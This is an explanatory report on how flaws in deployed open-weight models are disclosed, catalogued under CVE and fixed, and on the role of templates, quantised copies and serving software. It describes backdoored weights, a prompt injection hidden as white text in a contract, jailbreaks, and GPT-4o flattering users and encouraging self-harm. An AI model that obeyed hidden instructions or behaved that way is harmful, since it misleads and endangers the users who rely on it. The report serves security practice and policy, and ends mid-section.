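# Security notices, replacements and decisions not to update for deployed open-weight AI models

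## What makes up a deployed open-weight model, and who can change it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they determine how it responds to an input. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science of AI risk, notes that an organisation that runs such a model on its own machines keeps control of its data and can adapt the model to a narrow job, such as legal drafting or medical note-taking.

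Models, like other software, turn out to have flaws after release. A model may still be open to manipulation that its developer thought it had trained out, or the program that runs it may have a security hole. OpenAI can correct a flaw in ChatGPT on its own machines, and users get the corrected version without doing anything. Nobody can correct every downloaded copy of a model this way, so the organisation that runs a copy (the deployer, as opposed to the developer that trained and published the model) has to learn of the flaw, check whether its copy has it, and choose whether to repair the model, replace it or leave it alone.

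Open-weight does not mean open source, though people often use the words interchangeably. Most developers publish the weights and keep back the training code and data, as Bengio and colleagues point out. So a deployer can alter the numbers it has downloaded, but it can't rerun the training that produced them with the mistake taken out. (It usually couldn't afford to anyway. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.)

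### The parts of one chatbot

Suppose a law firm runs a staff chatbot on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Several other publishers have also contributed to the deployed system, and a flaw can come from any of them, even though the staff would probably say that they use "OpenAI's model".

OpenAI trained the weights and put them on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site that hosts models for download). A few much smaller files come with them. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the numbered fragments of words that a model works with, and turns the model's output back into text. The configuration records the model's structure so that a program can load it. It often also includes default settings for generating text.

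A language model only continues a sequence of tokens and has no built-in notion of a conversation. The chat template converts a conversation into a single sequence, with special marker tokens to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply should start. Different models expect different markers, even when they descend from the same original. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that come from the Mistral-7B base model but mark the user's turn differently. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Hugging Face called this loss of performance "severe, silent" in its announcement of the feature, *Chat Templates*. The failure is easy to miss because the model still loads and answers.

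Developers get these small files wrong fairly often. In January 2025, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that Microsoft had released its Phi-4 model with one bug in the tokenizer and another in the chat template. The bugs explained the stray end-of-message markers he had been seeing in his experiments. The corrected copies came from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and adapting open models, not from Microsoft.

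Something similar happened with gpt-oss. OpenAI had published a separate library, Harmony, that puts conversations into the format intended for the model, but most serving programs use the chat template instead. Unsloth's *gpt-oss* guide describes running the same conversation through both and comparing the results. The template added line breaks, put stray backslashes into some of the model's calls to outside tools, and put the wrong label on the reasoning before a tool call. Unsloth corrected the template in its own copies until the two outputs matched character for character, and some of its corrections later went into OpenAI's official repository.

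Anyone who holds a copy of the model can change its chat template. The template is plain text in one of the tokenizer's files, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows how to replace it in a few lines of code. One user has published a replacement chat template for gpt-oss, *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, with checks against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The checks run by default, but a single setting turns them off. A safeguard can therefore be in the template rather than the weights, and someone can remove it while tidying the template.

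The firm may also have an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for a task such as contract review and leaves the original weights unchanged. Firms train their own adapters or download other people's. An adapter fits only the weights it was trained on, so the firm can't reuse it if it switches models.

The firm probably didn't download OpenAI's own files. Many deployers use a quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits into less memory. These copies mostly come from third parties, often in a format named GGUF that packs weights, tokenizer and template into one file. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs to count downloads of models less than a year old. In the year to August 2025, three groups that specialise in repackaging other people's models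 accounted for over 22% of those downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, against 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most downloaded original developer. The count covers image generators as well as chatbots, and downloads are only a rough measure of use. Still, a notice that names only the developer's own files will miss many deployments.

Compressing a model can also weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks, according to guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA described in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026). The firm's contract-review tests would not reveal the weakened protections.

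The next component is the serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests. Common choices are llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM. These programs have ordinary bugs, like any program that listens on a network, and they also affect what the model produces. In 2026 a user on Hugging Face's forum investigated why many models behaved oddly in Ollama, using a compressed copy of Google's Gemma 4 as the test case. The user reports in *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* that the file contained the full chat template, but Ollama received a generic 159-byte one when it fetched the model from Hugging Face. The version that Ollama hosts did not seem to have the problem. If the user is right, neither Google nor the publisher of the compressed copy made a mistake, and inspecting the model file would not have revealed the problem.

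The last part is the application, which the law firm writes or buys. It includes the web page, the standing instructions to the model, the search through the firm's documents, and any filters that check what goes in and comes out. The deployer can add filters that the developer of a general-purpose model would not have thought of. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a US government analysis from 2024, gives the example of an online therapy chatbot, whose makers can add filters for harmful mental health content. The deployer can remove filters just as easily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards outside the model as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

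Even the people modifying a model can find this confusing. In *Guidance Needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b (training it further on their own data), converting the result to GGUF and serving it in Ollama, with plans to move to other serving software later. They could not tell whether the default chat template still applied. Casper and colleagues argue that open-weight models pass through more stages of modification than closed ones, often across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to say who is accountable when something goes wrong.

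### Who can apply a fix

How much of this a deployer has to look after depends on where the model runs.

The provider of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to its machines through an API. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, which OpenAI could not recall and which had over 3 million downloads a month.

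Renting an open-weight model from a cloud host falls in between. The host keeps a copy on its machines, runs the serving software and charges for use. Microsoft (2026), for instance, offers NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on managed machines in its Azure cloud, and has a separate product, Foundry Local, for deployment on a customer's own premises. A host can patch its serving software or correct a template for all its customers at once. The developer can't make these changes itself and has to persuade the host, much as it would the law firm. If a customer has customised the model, swapping in new weights would undo the customer's work.

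An organisation that runs the model in-house has no provider that can apply the fix for it, and it may have nobody to claim against. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, warns that self-hosted deployments may lack the indemnities that come with many hosted services, under which the provider promises to cover certain losses.

| Where the flaw is | Closed model behind an API | Open-weight model on a cloud host | Open-weight model in-house |
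|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Host, or the customer if it chose or customised the weights | Deployer |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Provider | Usually the host | Deployer |
| Serving software | Provider | Host | Deployer |
| Application and its filters | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

The developer of an open-weight model does not appear in the last two columns. It can publish a correction, which may be the best one available, but someone else has to install it.

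### Why nothing reaches a downloaded copy

A file of weights is inert data that the serving software reads from disk. Nothing in the file opens a connection to the developer or checks for a newer version. The developer also generally doesn't know who has a copy. A hub can count downloads, but Longpre and colleagues found that automatic processes badly distort the raw counts. In their example, the test system for vLLM keeps downloading a small old model that hardly anyone uses. And a company that downloads a model once and runs it for two years counts as one download.

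Bengio and colleagues write that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas developers of open-weight models "cannot guarantee that updates will be adopted by users". Organisations that build on a model inherit its flaws, including its weaknesses to attack, and keep them until they act. The developer has only indirect options. It can stop offering the flawed version, which slows the spread, and it can publish a safer one to make the old one obsolete sooner, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests. Neither measure removes copies already in use.

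Deployers may also not want the update. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the incentives differ from those for ordinary software. A software patch usually makes the program better for its user, yet many users never install it, often because they don't know it exists. A safety update to a model often removes a behavior the old version had. The argument seems right for users who want that behavior. It applies less well to the law firm, which gains nothing from a chatbot that outsiders can manipulate, and it doesn't apply to the gpt-oss template corrections, which made the model work better.

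The isolation protects users from unexpected changes. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw reached its users without their asking for it. A law firm with its own copy of a model doesn't receive such updates. If it tested the chatbot on a few hundred contracts in March, the results still hold in October, although the old flaws also remain.

However, the copy stays the same only if the deployer's own software doesn't replace it. Some set-ups fetch the model by name each time they start, so they pick up any changes its publisher has made on the hub. The serving software can change in the same way. Hugging Face's page for gpt-oss-120b, where a user posted *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, includes a command that installs the latest version of the serving program SGLang. Two firms that run it six months apart can end up with different versions. Deployers can prevent this by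 pinning, which means fixing a deployment to one exact version of each model and program.

### From a flaw to a response

A flaw in a deployed model gets a considered response only if someone finds it, a notice goes out, and the deployer identifies the affected copy and then chooses what to do.

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 describes vulnerability disclosure as telling users that someone has found a flaw in a model. The flaw may be a bug in code, such as a security hole in the serving software, or a behavioural flaw, meaning a weakness in what the model does. People disagree about whether to call a behavioural flaw a vulnerability. In software security, the standard notice is an advisory, a published statement that names the flaw, lists the affected versions and explains what to do.

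News of the template errors in gpt-oss came out in a less orderly way. Unsloth described them in its guide, and users posted further reports on the model's hub pages. One user made the large claim, in a report titled *remove "commentary" from the valid channel list*, that a single line in the template broke the model on nearly every task that didn't involve tools. The law firm would have learned of these errors only by reading the guide or the hub pages. It would then have had to find out which template its own copy contained and, given the Gemma 4 episode, which one its serving software used.

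If its copy did have the errors, a repair would have been enough. A repair deals with a flaw while the deployer keeps the same model, using a fix such as a corrected template, a newer version of the serving software or a filter in front of the model. A replacement is a different set of weights, either the developer's suggested successor or a model the deployer picks for itself. Downloading a replacement may take an hour, but migration, the work of moving a deployment to it, takes far longer because the firm has to retrain its adapter, rewrite its standing instructions and test the contract review again. That work is a large part of why a deployer might accept that an advisory applies and still decide to keep the old model.

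## What counts as a vulnerability in a model?

The law firm's IT staff probably have a routine for flaws in ordinary software. When a supplier publishes an advisory with a number from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of security flaws, they check whether they run an affected version. The same routine covers some flaws in open-weight models, but others have no CVE number, and security specialists disagree about whether they should have one.

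### Four kinds of flaw

Serving software has ordinary bugs. One might let a user read another user's conversations, or let a stranger on the network crash the server. Such a bug can affect every model the software serves, and a corrected version of the software removes it.

A model file can also run code when a program loads it. Weights are normally just data, but developers have long saved them in Python's pickle format, which can include instructions that Python carries out as it opens the file. An attacker who adds such instructions to a model file can take over the machine of anyone who loads it, even if they never run the model. Saving the weights in a format that holds only data removes this risk.

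Weights can hide a backdoor, too. Someone trains the model on doctored examples so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. A backdoored model that reviews contracts might miss an unfavourable clause whenever the contract contains a certain phrase. Loading the file does no harm, and the model would probably pass the firm's usual tests.

A behavioural flaw is a weakness that ordinary training left in the model, rather than one that someone planted. For example, a model may recite private data from its training set or give way to manipulation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaks, which get a model to break its safety rules. The law firm has more reason to worry about prompt injection. The other side in a negotiation could send a contract with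 an instruction to the model, in white text on a white background, to report no unusual terms.

### How CVE defines a vulnerability

CVE dates from 1999. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains it with backing from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Each flaw gets an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, so that the supplier, its customers and the makers of scanning tools can be sure they mean the same flaw. Organisations known as numbering authorities, including Microsoft and OpenAI, assign the identifiers, often for flaws in their own products.

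An identifier names a flaw without indicating how urgent it is, as speakers stressed at a July 2026 forum (notes published by the CVE Program, 2026).

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, this means they can read what they shouldn't, change what they shouldn't, or stop the product from working. The definition also describes a vulnerability more loosely, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy".

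An older version of the definition, quoted in Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, required the weakness to be in "the computational logic (e.g., code)" of software or hardware. That would be a strained description of several billion learned numbers. A published set of weights fits more easily under the newer version's broader term, "product".

Several other rules favour assigning an identifier. A numbering authority must not base this decision solely on the fact that the technology is AI. It should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and even if it can't reach a clear decision after an honest effort.

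Many bugs in the software around models already have identifiers. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 897 different identifiers mentioned in the public issue trackers of 94 machine-learning projects, though these trackers may also mention bugs in other software that the projects use. Attacks on models themselves have occasionally received identifiers too. The CVE Program (2023) gave the example of CVE-2019-20634, which relates to cloning a machine-learning model, and noted that numbering authorities might not know they could already request identifiers for AI flaws.

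### NVIDIA's argument against identifiers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that people who propose an identifier for a model are nearly always describing something else. Often it is a bug in the framework or application, meaning the software that loads the model and the software built around it. Sometimes it is tampering somewhere between the developer and the user, which NVIDIA would rather handle with checks on where files came from. Otherwise it is a statistical property that trained models have in general, such as memorising some of their data. (NVIDIA publishes open-weight models itself, so it has a stake in the answer.)

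NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field such as a search box and the website passes them to its database. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the website, which should have cleaned up the input. NVIDIA argues that a model responding to a manipulative prompt is likewise applying its parameters as trained, and that the application around it should have restricted access or caught the prompt.

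NVIDIA asks two questions to decide whether a model should get an identifier. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it rather than restate an attack that works on all models. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases, and it thinks identifiers for those cases would add noise to a catalogue meant for "discrete, fixable weaknesses".

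The exception is deliberate poisoning, where someone plants a backdoor during training. The poisoned weights are a particular file that people can track, so an identifier may be worth having. Even here, NVIDIA often prefers checks on where the data and files came from.

The database comparison is imperfect. Website programmers can reliably keep commands separate from the text that users type, but a language model receives its instructions and the contract as one sequence of tokens, with no equivalent separation. This difference matters under the CVE Program's rules. Where one product is vulnerable because it uses the functionality of another, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier if there was a secure way to use that functionality; otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. Someone who believes that no application can use a model securely could cite that rule in favour of an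 identifier for the model.

NVIDIA reasonably replies that an application can limit the damage even if it can't stop the manipulation. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system that can write to a database.

### Putting four findings through the test

Suppose a security consultant examines the law firm's chatbot and finds one flaw of each kind. NVIDIA's questions give roughly these answers:

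| Finding | Did the model fail in a way that breaks security? | Is the problem unique to this model? | What gets an identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The serving software lets one user read another's conversations | No | No, other models on that software have it too | The serving software |
| An adapter saved as a pickle file runs an attacker's code on loading | No, the code runs before the model does | No, any pickle file can do it | The loading software, if it is at fault |
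| A quantised copy has a backdoor that makes it skip certain clauses | Yes | Yes, it is in this one file | Possibly the weights |
| Hidden text in a contract makes the model report no unusual terms | No, it computes as trained | No, the trick works on many models | At most the application |

Only the serving bug is sure to leave with an identifier.

The firm needs to know which adapter to delete, but an identifier for the loading software would only warn it about pickle files in general. Under the CVE rules, general-purpose malicious code can't count as a vulnerability, but a product that someone has modified to make it malicious may. So a maliciously modified copy of a well-known adapter might get an identifier, but an adapter that was malicious from the start probably wouldn't.

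The backdoor is hard to reconcile with the rest of NVIDIA's argument. A backdoored model also applies its parameters as trained, which was the reason for not attributing a successful jailbreak to the model. The backdoor differs because somebody put it there on purpose and it exists in one identifiable file. The identifiable file matters more to a deployer, and some behavioural flaws also exist in one.

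For the hidden text, NVIDIA would look for the vulnerability in the application. If the firm bought its chatbot from a vendor, and the hidden text made it reveal another client's documents, the vendor's product could get a CVE identifier. If the firm wrote the application itself, there will be no record, because under the CVE rules products that were never publicly available shouldn't get an identifier. A thousand firms could build the same weakness into private applications on the same model, and NVIDIA's approach might not produce a public record for any of them.

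### What the CVE Program and OpenAI have decided

The CVE Program has been working for over two years on what counts as a vulnerability in AI. It formed an AI Working Group in August 2024, according to *No CVE No Problem The Dangerous Blind Spot in AI Security*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. By December, the group had written a survey to find out what people considered "CVE-able" in AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) record that a Board member called for clear guidelines soon because outside organisations might otherwise set the scope.

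The group then started a playbook to help organisations that release products containing AI decide when a flaw should get an identifier. The CVE Program (2025) expected to review a first draft on May 12, 2025, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records. A draft reached the Board on October 1. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe it as focused on prompt injection and bugs in how programs load model files. The group told the Board that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The Board asked for clear criteria and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

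According to Zafran, one of the group's early conclusions is that a prompt injection generally shouldn't get an identifier if it merely gets past a model's defences, but can if it produces a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data. This follows an existing CVE rule that bypassing "inherently imperfect detection" is not normally a vulnerability. On this view, a model's refusals are something like a spam filter, which is expected to miss some spam, so each message it misses isn't a new flaw.

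Official guidance hadn't got much further by late 2026. The assignment rules that took effect in August don't mention prompt injection or weights. The programme's July forum on AI dealt instead with AI tools that find software bugs faster than people can process the reports.

Each numbering authority applies the general definition to its own products. OpenAI's policy, published on November 20, 2025, covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the company's systems, data or the software it distributes (OpenAI, 2025). Jailbreaks, hallucinations (made-up false statements) and ways around its content policies are out of scope, and OpenAI asks people to report them through separate safety channels.

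OpenAI will generally assign identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, including those that users have to act on, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. This makes sense, since customers can't do anything about server flaws. By the same reasoning, gpt-oss is the OpenAI model whose flaws most need identifiers, because only the people running it can act on them. But the exclusion for model behaviour also covers gpt-oss. A security hole in Harmony, OpenAI's library for formatting gpt-oss conversations, could therefore get an identifier, while a jailbreak of gpt-oss itself would not.

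OpenAI's refusal need not be final. The supplier gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier. If it declines to assign one to a flaw that is already public, a supervising body within the CVE Program must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, have another authority assign the identifier. In principle, someone who published a gpt-oss jailbreak could ask for that decision. No authority seems eager to assign identifiers to model flaws, though. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body with its own AI safety arm, became a numbering authority in 2026, but TechInformed reports that its initial scope is vulnerabilities in its own software tools.

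### Why the missing identifier matters

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) makes the opposing case. Security teams decide what to fix first using severity scores and a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, both of which work with CVE identifiers. The company, which sells security products, argues that this system misses backdoored models and poisoned datasets. It wants AI identifiers added to the existing system because organisations already use it and would be slower to adopt a new one.

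Palo Alto Networks somewhat overstates how closed the CVE system is, since a maliciously modified product may already qualify for a record. Its practical point is stronger and also applies to behavioural flaws. A vulnerability scanner compares the software on a machine with published records, so it can't flag a jailbreak that has no record. A contract that obliges a supplier to fix every critical CVE within thirty days doesn't cover a flaw without a CVE number, and an internal deadline that runs from the date of the record never starts.

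Zafran advises organisations to treat AI weaknesses as real exposures even when they have no identifier. That is sensible, but each organisation then has to find the flaw, describe it and work out whether others have described the same one, which is work that CVE exists to spare them.

The CVE rules contain a good argument for assigning identifiers to flaws in open-weight models. Under the rules, a numbering authority (CNA) should assign one when a vulnerability "requires action or risk assessment by parties other than the CNA or Supplier". The deployer of an open-weight model always has to do something, if only decide that the flaw doesn't matter. The rule doesn't settle the dispute, because it applies only once a flaw counts as a vulnerability, but it makes NVIDIA's worry about identifiers nobody can act on less convincing for downloaded models.

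### Are behavioural flaws specific, and can anyone fix them?

The dispute depends a good deal on whether behavioural flaws belong to particular models, and many don't. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, describes "universal flaws" that can affect many general-purpose systems at once. Listing such a flaw under an identifier for one model would mislead deployers, who might switch to another model that has it too.

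Others are specific to one version or copy of a model. GPT-4o's excessive flattery came in with one update and went away when OpenAI withdrew it. Compression can weaken the protections in one quantised copy while the original keeps them. An identifier for that copy would tell the law firm what it needs to know, so the answer to NVIDIA's second question is yes. The first question is harder to answer, because excessive flattery is a bad trait in a chatbot, but it is a stretch to say that it violates confidentiality, integrity or availability.

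NVIDIA's requirement that a weakness be fixable isn't in the CVE rules, which call for identifiers whether or not a fix exists. Even flaws in products that no longer receive fixes can get them. Fixability does affect how flaws are counted, because two flaws get separate identifiers if someone could fix one without fixing the other. This test is usually clear for bugs in code but often unclear for jailbreaks. Suppose researchers publish a hundred wordings that get past a model's refusals, and retraining stops ninety of them. The rules on incomplete fixes allow the remaining ten to be treated either as the same flaw, partly fixed, or as new flaws. A numbering authority that can't tell whether flaws are separate should assign a single identifier, but one for "this model can be jailbroken" would stay open for the life of the model and give its users very little information.

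This seems a better objection than the claim that the model is only working as designed. The state of the catalogue also strengthens it. Some participants in the July 2026 forum said vulnerability reports had increased tenfold or more, and many described backlogs in publishing records. Assigning an identifier to every successful jailbreak would make these backlogs worse.

Neither problem arises when people can reproduce a flaw in one named set of weights but not in the previous version, or in only one of the original and its copy. Such a flaw has a definite location, and the deployer can respond to it, if only by going back a version. A rule limited to these cases would exclude most jailbreaks but still cover the weakened quantised copy. It would require the CVE Program to accept that a loss of safety protections can be a security impact, which the current definition leaves to judgement.

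### Reporting flaws outside CVE

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy related to "safety, security, or other undesirable effects". This is nearly the same as the second half of the CVE definition, except that the CVE definition covers only security policies. Under the broader definition, jailbreaks and excessive flattery count as flaws without anyone having to decide whether the model worked as designed.

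A survey of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents found little consistency. OpenAI's form for security researchers has 7 fields, while the form from MITRE's ATLAS project, which catalogues attacks on AI systems, has 53. Researchers who asked where to report flaws affecting several developers were often told to fill in several different forms. Developers told the survey team that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it, but of these details, most forms have a field only for the model's name. A report on an open-weight model would need further details, such as the quantised copy and chat template the reporter used.

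*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Another 44% had a channel but didn't mention AI flaws. Only 17%, typically companies that provide models, specified which AI flaws they would accept reports about.

The AI Vulnerability Database tries to catalogue flaws that CVE leaves out, and gives each entry its own identifier. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 vulnerabilities on the database's public site, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports, the latest from 2025. A scanner that relied on it would rarely find a match. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* instead sets out the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. Its author described the process as untested and planned to try parts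 of it at a public event where volunteers attack models.

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built in response to their survey, is more practical for someone who has just found a flaw. The reporter answers a few questions about the type of problem, and the form then shows only the relevant fields, six of which are mandatory. The form produces a standard, machine-readable report that the reporter can download or send to several recipients at once. The team developed the system with MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations.

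A shared form should save researchers much of the repeated work and make it more likely that every developer affected by a universal flaw hears about it. It helps the law firm less, because FLARE-AI sends reports to developers, coordinating bodies and incident registries. The firm would still depend on one of them to publish a notice that it could find and match to its own copy of the model.

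## How does a notice reach the organisation running the model?

People who find flaws publish them on web pages and in databases, and hardly anyone writes to the law firm directly. The firm learns of a flaw if its staff or tools look in the right place. It can also receive messages through a few routes, but only if someone there has signed up or left an email address.

| Route | Who writes the notice | How the deployer gets it | What the notice is attached to |
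|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | A numbering authority | A scanner or a person looks it up | A product and a range of versions |
| GitHub advisory | Usually the software's maintainers | GitHub alerts subscribers; others look it up | A package version or code repository |
| Release notes | The software's maintainers | Mostly looked up | One release |
| Linux distribution's tracker | The distribution's security team | Looked up; the fix comes with system updates | The distribution's own package |
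| Scan warning on a model hub | Automatic scanners | Looked up | A file in a repository |
| Newer-version banner | The publisher of the older model | Looked up | A repository page |
| Email about an access-restricted model | The model's publisher | Sent | A hub account |
| Cloud catalogue warning | The cloud provider | Appears when someone deploys the model | A version in the catalogue |
| Government evaluation | A public agency | Looked up | A named model |

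None of these routes normally relies on a hash of the weights, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The hash would still match if someone copied or renamed the file.

### CVE records and the scanners that read them

A vulnerability scanner can match a CVE record to the firm's software only if the record describes the product in a machine-readable form. For example, a record that GitHub issued for llama.cpp marks every build before b8492 as affected (MITRE, 2026), so a scanner that has the firm's build number can check whether it falls in that range.

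Other llama.cpp records identify versions differently. The record in Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) gives only the commit code "bec4772f6", which identifies a single state of the project's source. The record in Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* covers llama.cpp "up to 0.4.0". OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, ties its entry for another flaw to the project's source repository. A firm that knows its copy only as "build 9000" has to look up how that build corresponds to a commit code or version number before it can compare them.

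Matching a notice to installed software is easier when people install the software through a package manager, which keeps a list of exact versions. LMCache, an add-on that lets vLLM reuse earlier computations, is a Python package installed this way. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reproduces an advisory for a critical flaw in versions from 0.3.9 up to, but not including, 0.5.6. Any tool that can read the list of installed packages can check for an affected version.

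### NIST's change to the National Vulnerability Database

Many scanners also depend on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST. The NVD takes in every CVE record, and its analysts used to add a severity score and a standardised list of affected products to each one, which NIST calls enrichment. The product list matters most here because it gives scanners a consistent name to match when the original record is vague.

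On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability record submitted to its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference on the day of the change, "Our ability to keep up is just not there."

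NIST now gives priority to three groups of flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026): those that attackers are known to exploit, those affecting US federal systems, and those in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical. All other flaws still appear in the database, but are labelled "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, which it will do as resources allow.

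The criteria don't mention AI, but they probably exclude much AI software. A serving program used mainly by private firms may meet none of them until someone attacks it. Intruder shows the NVD status of the August 2026 flaw in llama.cpp as "Deferred", and Intruder's *CVE-2026-78148* (2026) shows the same status for a second flaw. Ollama might be more likely to meet the federal criterion, since a US defence software repository carries it.

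How much this affects a deployer depends on the scanner. A scanner that relies on NIST's product list may have nothing to match. The effect is much smaller if the scanner reads version ranges directly from CVE records, or from GitHub and OSV, provided the numbering authority filled in the range properly. The law firm's IT staff could ask their scanner's vendor which kind they have.

Severity scores have become less uniform too. NIST used to score every record itself, even if the numbering authority had already done so, but now it routinely adds no score of its own when the authority has provided one. Intruder lists the first August flaw as medium severity (6.9 out of 10) under version 4.0 of the standard scoring system and high (7.3) under version 3.1. If the firm requires high-severity flaws to be fixed within a month, that deadline applies to this flaw only under version 3.1.

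### GitHub, release notes and Linux distributions

Most serving software is developed in public on GitHub, where maintainers can publish security advisories alongside the code. They can also request a CVE identifier from GitHub, which is a numbering authority and assigned the one for the llama.cpp flaw fixed in b8492. GitHub can automatically alert developers whose projects there list an affected package. Anyone with an account can also "watch" a repository and choose to hear only about security alerts or new releases. This is probably the easiest way for the law firm to receive notices, but it has to watch each program's repository separately, and the method works only if the maintainers write advisories.

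Release notes are less reliable because maintainers write them mainly to describe new features. *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, an update request in the US defence repository, proposes upgrading from Ollama 0.12.11 and includes the notes for dozens of releases along the way. The notes cover changes ranging from new models to a fix for image attachments, and a reviewer would have to work out which lines concern security.

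Some organisations install serving software from their Linux distribution instead. Distributions keep their own lists of affected packages, since they may ship an older version or apply fixes themselves. Debian marks llama.cpp as vulnerable to CVE-2026-86317 in its testing and unstable releases. Red Hat's security team also opens reports for packages that volunteers maintain, but Chamberlain (2026) warns in a report on a llama.cpp flaw that the team does this on a "best effort basis". The volunteers have to establish whether the flaw affects their package. Neither route notifies a deployer that installed llama.cpp directly from GitHub.

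### Notices on the model hub

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and unsafe pickle files, and shows the results next to the files. Someone browsing the repository sees the warning before downloading, but someone who fetches the model with a script may not, unless the script requests the scan result from the hub. These scans check for malicious code, so a clean result doesn't show how a model will behave, and a model with a backdoor in its weights would pass.

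A model's publisher can also point users to a successor. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a `new_version` field in the model card, the description file that accompanies a model. When the publisher fills in this field on the older model's card, Hugging Face shows a banner there with a link to the successor. If the successor also has a successor, the link goes to the latest version.

The field is voluntary, and publishers don't always think of it. Two Hugging Face employees, victor, in *Point to newer version*, and Aarsen, in *Optional*, prepared the edit for publishers themselves and offered it on the models' pages. Aarsen told one publisher that some people would rather not have the button. (That publisher accepted it.)

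The banner is also a poor security notice. It doesn't give a reason, so a deployer can't tell whether the new version fixes a dangerous flaw or is only better at maths. It appears on the publisher's own page but not on the pages of quantised copies, where many deployers got their files. The field is machine-readable, though, so the firm could run a short script each week to check whether a banner has been added to the page it downloaded from.

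Publishers of access-restricted models have a better way to reach users. On Hugging Face, which calls these models gated, a user has to request access and share a username and email address with the publisher, who can download the list. Meta has released many of its Llama models this way. If Meta found a serious flaw in one, it could email everyone who had requested access through Hugging Face.

OpenAI didn't restrict access to gpt-oss, so it has no such list for the law firm's model. Meta's list for Llama covers only people who went through Meta's own page. A quantised copy in someone else's repository may have no restriction, and Meta doesn't know who uses it. An address on the list may also belong to an employee who tried the model once and has since left.

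### Cloud catalogues, sharing groups and government tests

Cloud providers can block a deployment as well as issue a warning. Amazon's SageMaker JumpStart is a catalogue of ready-to-run models. Version 2 of Amazon's Python library for it can return an error when a customer tries to deploy a model version marked as vulnerable or deprecated. The customer can override the error with a setting that allows such versions.

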